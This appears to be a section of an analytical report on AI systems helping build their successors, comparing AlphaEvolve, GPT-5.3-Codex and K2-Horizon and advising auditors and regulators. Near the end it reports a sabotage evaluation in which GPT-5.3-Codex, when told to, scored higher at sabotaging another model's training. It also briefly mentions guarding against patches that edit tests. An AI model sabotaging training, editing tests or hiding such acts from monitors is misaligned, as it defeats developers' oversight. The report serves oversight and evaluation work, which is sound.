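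The evidence for the chip channel has since strengthened. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from the following May, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs and reports that their silicon now includes a circuit the agent proposed. The agent also found rules for managing fast memory in two days, a job that used to take people months. But the update gives no figure for how much better the chips are.

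AlphaEvolve changed Google's infrastructure rather than its own search procedure, so the system that improved was Google's development process. Google DeepMind points out that the faster code also helps train the models inside AlphaEvolve. The speedup could therefore improve AlphaEvolve itself if Google uses the saved time for more training.

This is a lasting gain (L1) on Han and colleagues' scale of evidence. It reaches L2, an inherited change to the improver, only if the training code counts as part of the improver. Google DeepMind does not report the kind of controlled comparison that L3 requires.

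The gains are also small. If Gemini's training gets its share of the recovered computing power, the two software results together give it about 1.7% more effective compute (1.007 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.017). Doubling effective compute would take about 41 gains of that size.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". This means that early versions of the model worked on later ones.

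OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold to the new model and to find bugs in how the scaffold assembled the model's context. Some other work that OpenAI lists belongs to no channel. For example, Codex adjusted the number of chips to cope with surges of users at launch, which made the service steadier for customers but did not improve any later AI.

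The parts that changed were therefore the scaffold and the training process. Fixing a bug in a training run is systems engineering unless it changes how the model learns, and OpenAI does not list the fixes it adopted, so we can't tell which kind they were. People chose the problems and decided what to do with the results. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American. His description fits GPT-5.3-Codex better than OpenAI's own phrase does.

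The case for L2 is reasonable, because Codex kept working in the scaffold it had helped adapt. The case rests on OpenAI's account, without published records of the changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also gives some evidence on whether the model had become better at improving AI. The model performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at reproducing code changes from a large internal repository, and slightly worse at diagnosing 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model was clearly better at some other work, scoring 77.3% on a test of command-line use, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor.

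With only 20 problems, a single answer changes the score by five points, so the slight drop means little. The tests also cannot show how good the model would have been without its early versions' help. But if that help had made Codex a much better AI researcher, these scores should have risen, and they did not.

### K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, of which AI wrote about 10 trillion.

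Most of this text came from other developers' models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B also invented 259 million programming tasks. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to write similar tasks, so the team gave GPT-OSS-120B random combinations of a programming concept, a snippet of real code, and settings such as difficulty and subject. People also chose how much of each kind of text to include, using small training runs to predict which mix would work best at full size.

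Nobody checked most of the AI-written text for correctness. The team did not compare the mathematics solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid steps, which strict filtering would throw away. This looks like an exception to Chen, Wang and Qu's pattern, in which stronger evaluators accompany stronger improvement. But other companies may already have used strong evaluators to train the models that wrote the text.

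*It's All Training* (2026) provides a cleaner test of whether AI-written data helps. It compared three models with about 600 million weights that differed only in their training data. One learned from text that AI had generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and a few other sources. The other two learned from ordinary Wikipedia text and from educational documents. The first model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two had extra training in answering questions.

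This is good evidence that the data made the difference, at least in very small models. But a much stronger model wrote the examples used to train the generators, so some of the gain may have come from that model's ability. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang et al., 2026) shows that AI-written data can help without a stronger teacher. Its generator learned from the same documents as the model it helped. With total computing power held equal, the generated text brought up to 60% of the improvement available from 20 times as much unique data.

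Developers can also pre-train models without synthetic data. Microsoft (2026) chose to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1 only on human-generated data, using 30 trillion tokens.

K2-Horizon learned from other companies' models, so this counts as self-improvement only within the widest boundary, the whole AI field. The evidence reaches L1 at most because the models that wrote the data never changed. The process would become recursive if K2-Horizon wrote better data for its successor than its own teachers had written for it. One small exception is a fix for the two models with roughly 4 and 7 billion weights. Long training made them prone to repeating themselves, so the team collected examples of this from their own output and used the examples to train them to stop.

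### The cases side by side

| | AlphaEvolve | GPT-5.3-Codex | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that improved | Google's development process | A line of Codex versions, with OpenAI's staff | The AI field |
| Input loop | Software, for training code and scheduling; chip technology, for circuits | Software | Software |
| Part changed | Training code, job scheduling and chip circuits | Scaffold and training process | Training data, and through it the weights |
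| Evidence of recursion | L1, or L2 if training code is part of the improver | L2 on OpenAI's account, but no better at tests of AI research | L1 at most |
| Human role | Chose problems, wrote evaluators, debugged searches | Chose problems, decided what to do with results | Designed the data generation, chose the mix |

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ most in how they classify GPT-5.3-Codex. It meets Willison's definition but not Anthropic's, and it falls below OpenAI's "High" threshold. These classifications are compatible because Willison asks whether AI helped train its successor, Anthropic asks whether it needed people to do so, and OpenAI asks how capable it was.

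The list of six parts (data, architecture, training algorithm, weights, scaffold and computing time per answer) doesn't cover AlphaEvolve's faster training code, scheduling rule or chip circuit, so someone who used only that list could report that nothing had changed. The three-loop scheme covers all three results, but it puts both GPT-5.3-Codex and K2-Horizon under software, even though debugging a training run has very little in common with writing trillions of tokens of practice material.

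A case that grades higher on autonomy can also have weaker evidence of recursion. AI wrote far more of K2-Horizon's data than anyone could read, yet K2-Horizon has the weakest evidence of recursion of the three cases. Codex has the strongest, although it worked alongside OpenAI's staff throughout.

### Common errors

One gain can easily be counted in two channels. AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1% describe the same improvement, measured on one operation and on the whole training run. K2-Horizon's weights are a result of its data, so counting both would also count one gain twice. This error shows up when the listed gains multiply to more than the measured total. Suppose a company credits better data with a 1.5-fold gain and better weights with another 1.5-fold gain. Together they should make the new system 2.25 times as good, so if a direct comparison finds only 1.5, the company has probably counted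 the same gain twice. Another good check is to undo one of the changes and see whether both gains disappear, which would mean they were the same gain.

If the "software" category includes data, a better dataset can look like a better way of learning. One model in *It's All Training* came within five points of Qwen3-0.6B's average score on multiple-choice tests after training on a small fraction as many tokens. An analyst who measures efficiency in tokens might credit a new training algorithm, but the model's design was fairly conventional and its training text was unusual. Counting tokens also leaves out the computing power that other models used to write the text. An analyst can check for this error by training the old and new methods on the same data. If the advantage disappears, it came from the data.

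People who mistake autonomy for recursion usually report how long a system ran without human involvement, but not which version of the improver did each round of work. Recording the improver's version at the start and end of the run is often enough to tell whether the run was recursive.

Volume is also a poor guide to progress. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is only a few lines of code, and its 2025 circuit change simplified the design. A claim that relies mainly on a count of lines, agent-hours or tokens probably mistakes volume for progress. Length can also be a poor guide to the difficulty of data. The *K2-Horizon* team selected 8.1 million mathematics problems with especially long AI-written solutions, expecting them to be the hardest, but more than half only required determining whether a large number was prime or composite.

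### Labels that move when someone redraws the design

Suppose a coding agent's scaffold blocks any patch that edits the tests, and an evaluator accepts the remaining patches if they pass. An engineer then moves the blocking rule into the evaluator, so the scaffold lets every patch through. Someone who compares the two versions part by part will record a looser scaffold and a stricter evaluator, even though the same patches succeed as before.

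Lu proved a general version of this, called guard transfer. In Lu's framework, a system can solve a task if some record of its work passes two stages. Exp determines which records the system may submit, and Core checks them. A guard, g, is an additional check that always gives the same answer for the same task and record, and that a computer can run reasonably quickly. With everything else fixed, these two designs can solve exactly the same tasks:

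(Exp ∧ g, Core) and (Exp, g ∧ Core)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In both designs, a record succeeds only if it passes Exp, g and Core, so it makes no difference which component applies g.

Lu gives a small example with one task and two possible records, a and b.

| Design | Records it may submit | Records its checker would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | a | a |
| New system | a | a and b |
| New system, redrawn | a and b | a |

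The new system's checker seems to differ from the old one's. Moving the guard makes the checkers match, and the difference then seems to be in what the system may submit. But a succeeds and b fails in all three designs, so neither change added any ability.

This affects any scheme that sorts improvements by component, including those that separate the scaffold from the evaluator or the learner from the improver. The labels are still useful to an engineer who needs to know where to look. The result covers which tasks a system can solve, not how quickly it solves them. For example, a scaffold that rejects bad patches early might save the evaluator a lot of work.

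The remedy is to compare what the whole system can do before and after a change. Lu did this exactly for small logic programs. A repair agent could solve 81 tasks when it was allowed to change only some of a program's operations, and 2,187 when it was allowed to change all of them. Lu proved for one of the added tasks that no program allowed under the old permissions could solve it. But the wider permissions also gave the agent many more candidates to search, so with a small search budget it might solve fewer tasks than before.

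Nobody can list every task a real coding agent might solve. A fixed set of tests not used to develop the agent is a practical substitute, though it can miss some of the agent's abilities.

### Choosing a scheme

A **forecaster** should start with the three input loops because they have different delays. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule worked on machines that Google already had, while its circuit had to wait for a new generation of chips. The forecaster should add training data from the list of parts as a separate input, so that text bought from people does not inflate the estimated returns to software research. The forecaster also needs to know how much of each gain makes the next improvement easier, which tests of recursion can show.

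For a **safety auditor**, the list of parts is the best place to start because it shows what has changed since the last safety test. The auditor must also record who proposed, judged and approved each change, an idea taken from the work on autonomy, and then test the whole agent again in case the labels have changed.

GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the record of approvals matters. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether the model could sabotage another model's training when told to. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tests did not establish whether it could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring, and Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall. Still, early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its training, so an auditor would want to know which version suggested each fix and who checked it.

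A **regulator** needs rules that a company can apply and an inspector can check, so thresholds like those in the companies' safety frameworks are the natural choice. But a threshold for ability alone is too narrow. OpenAI reported that Codex had powerfully accelerated its teams, but found that the model fell short of "High" for self-improvement. The regulator should therefore also measure the pace of research against a fixed earlier period, and ask for a range instead of a single figure.

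Regulators also need to decide which organisations count as part of the system. A rule that covered only a developer's use of its own models would miss most of K2-Horizon's AI-written data, because other companies' models produced it. The three input loops would help identify suppliers and chip designers that such a rule might also miss.

A **reviewer of research** will get the most from Han and colleagues' evidence levels, which separate a better agent from a better improver. The reviewer should use the list of parts to request experiments that change one thing at a time, as *It's All Training* did with data. The reviewer also needs to know what the evaluator was and which choices people made, since an AlphaEvolve search can depend heavily on how researchers set it up and debug it. If a paper claims recursion, the most useful extra experiment is usually the controlled comparison that L3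 requires.
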